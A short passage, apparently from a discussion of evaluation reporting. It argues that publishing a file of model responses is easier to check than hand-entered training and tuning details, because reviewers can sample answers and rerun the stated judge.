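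Authors would still have to enter the training data and tuning budget by hand, and those entries are easy to get wrong or leave vague. A file of responses is much easier to check, because reviewers can draw 50 answers at random, run the stated judge on them, and see whether the verdicts roughly match the published ones.
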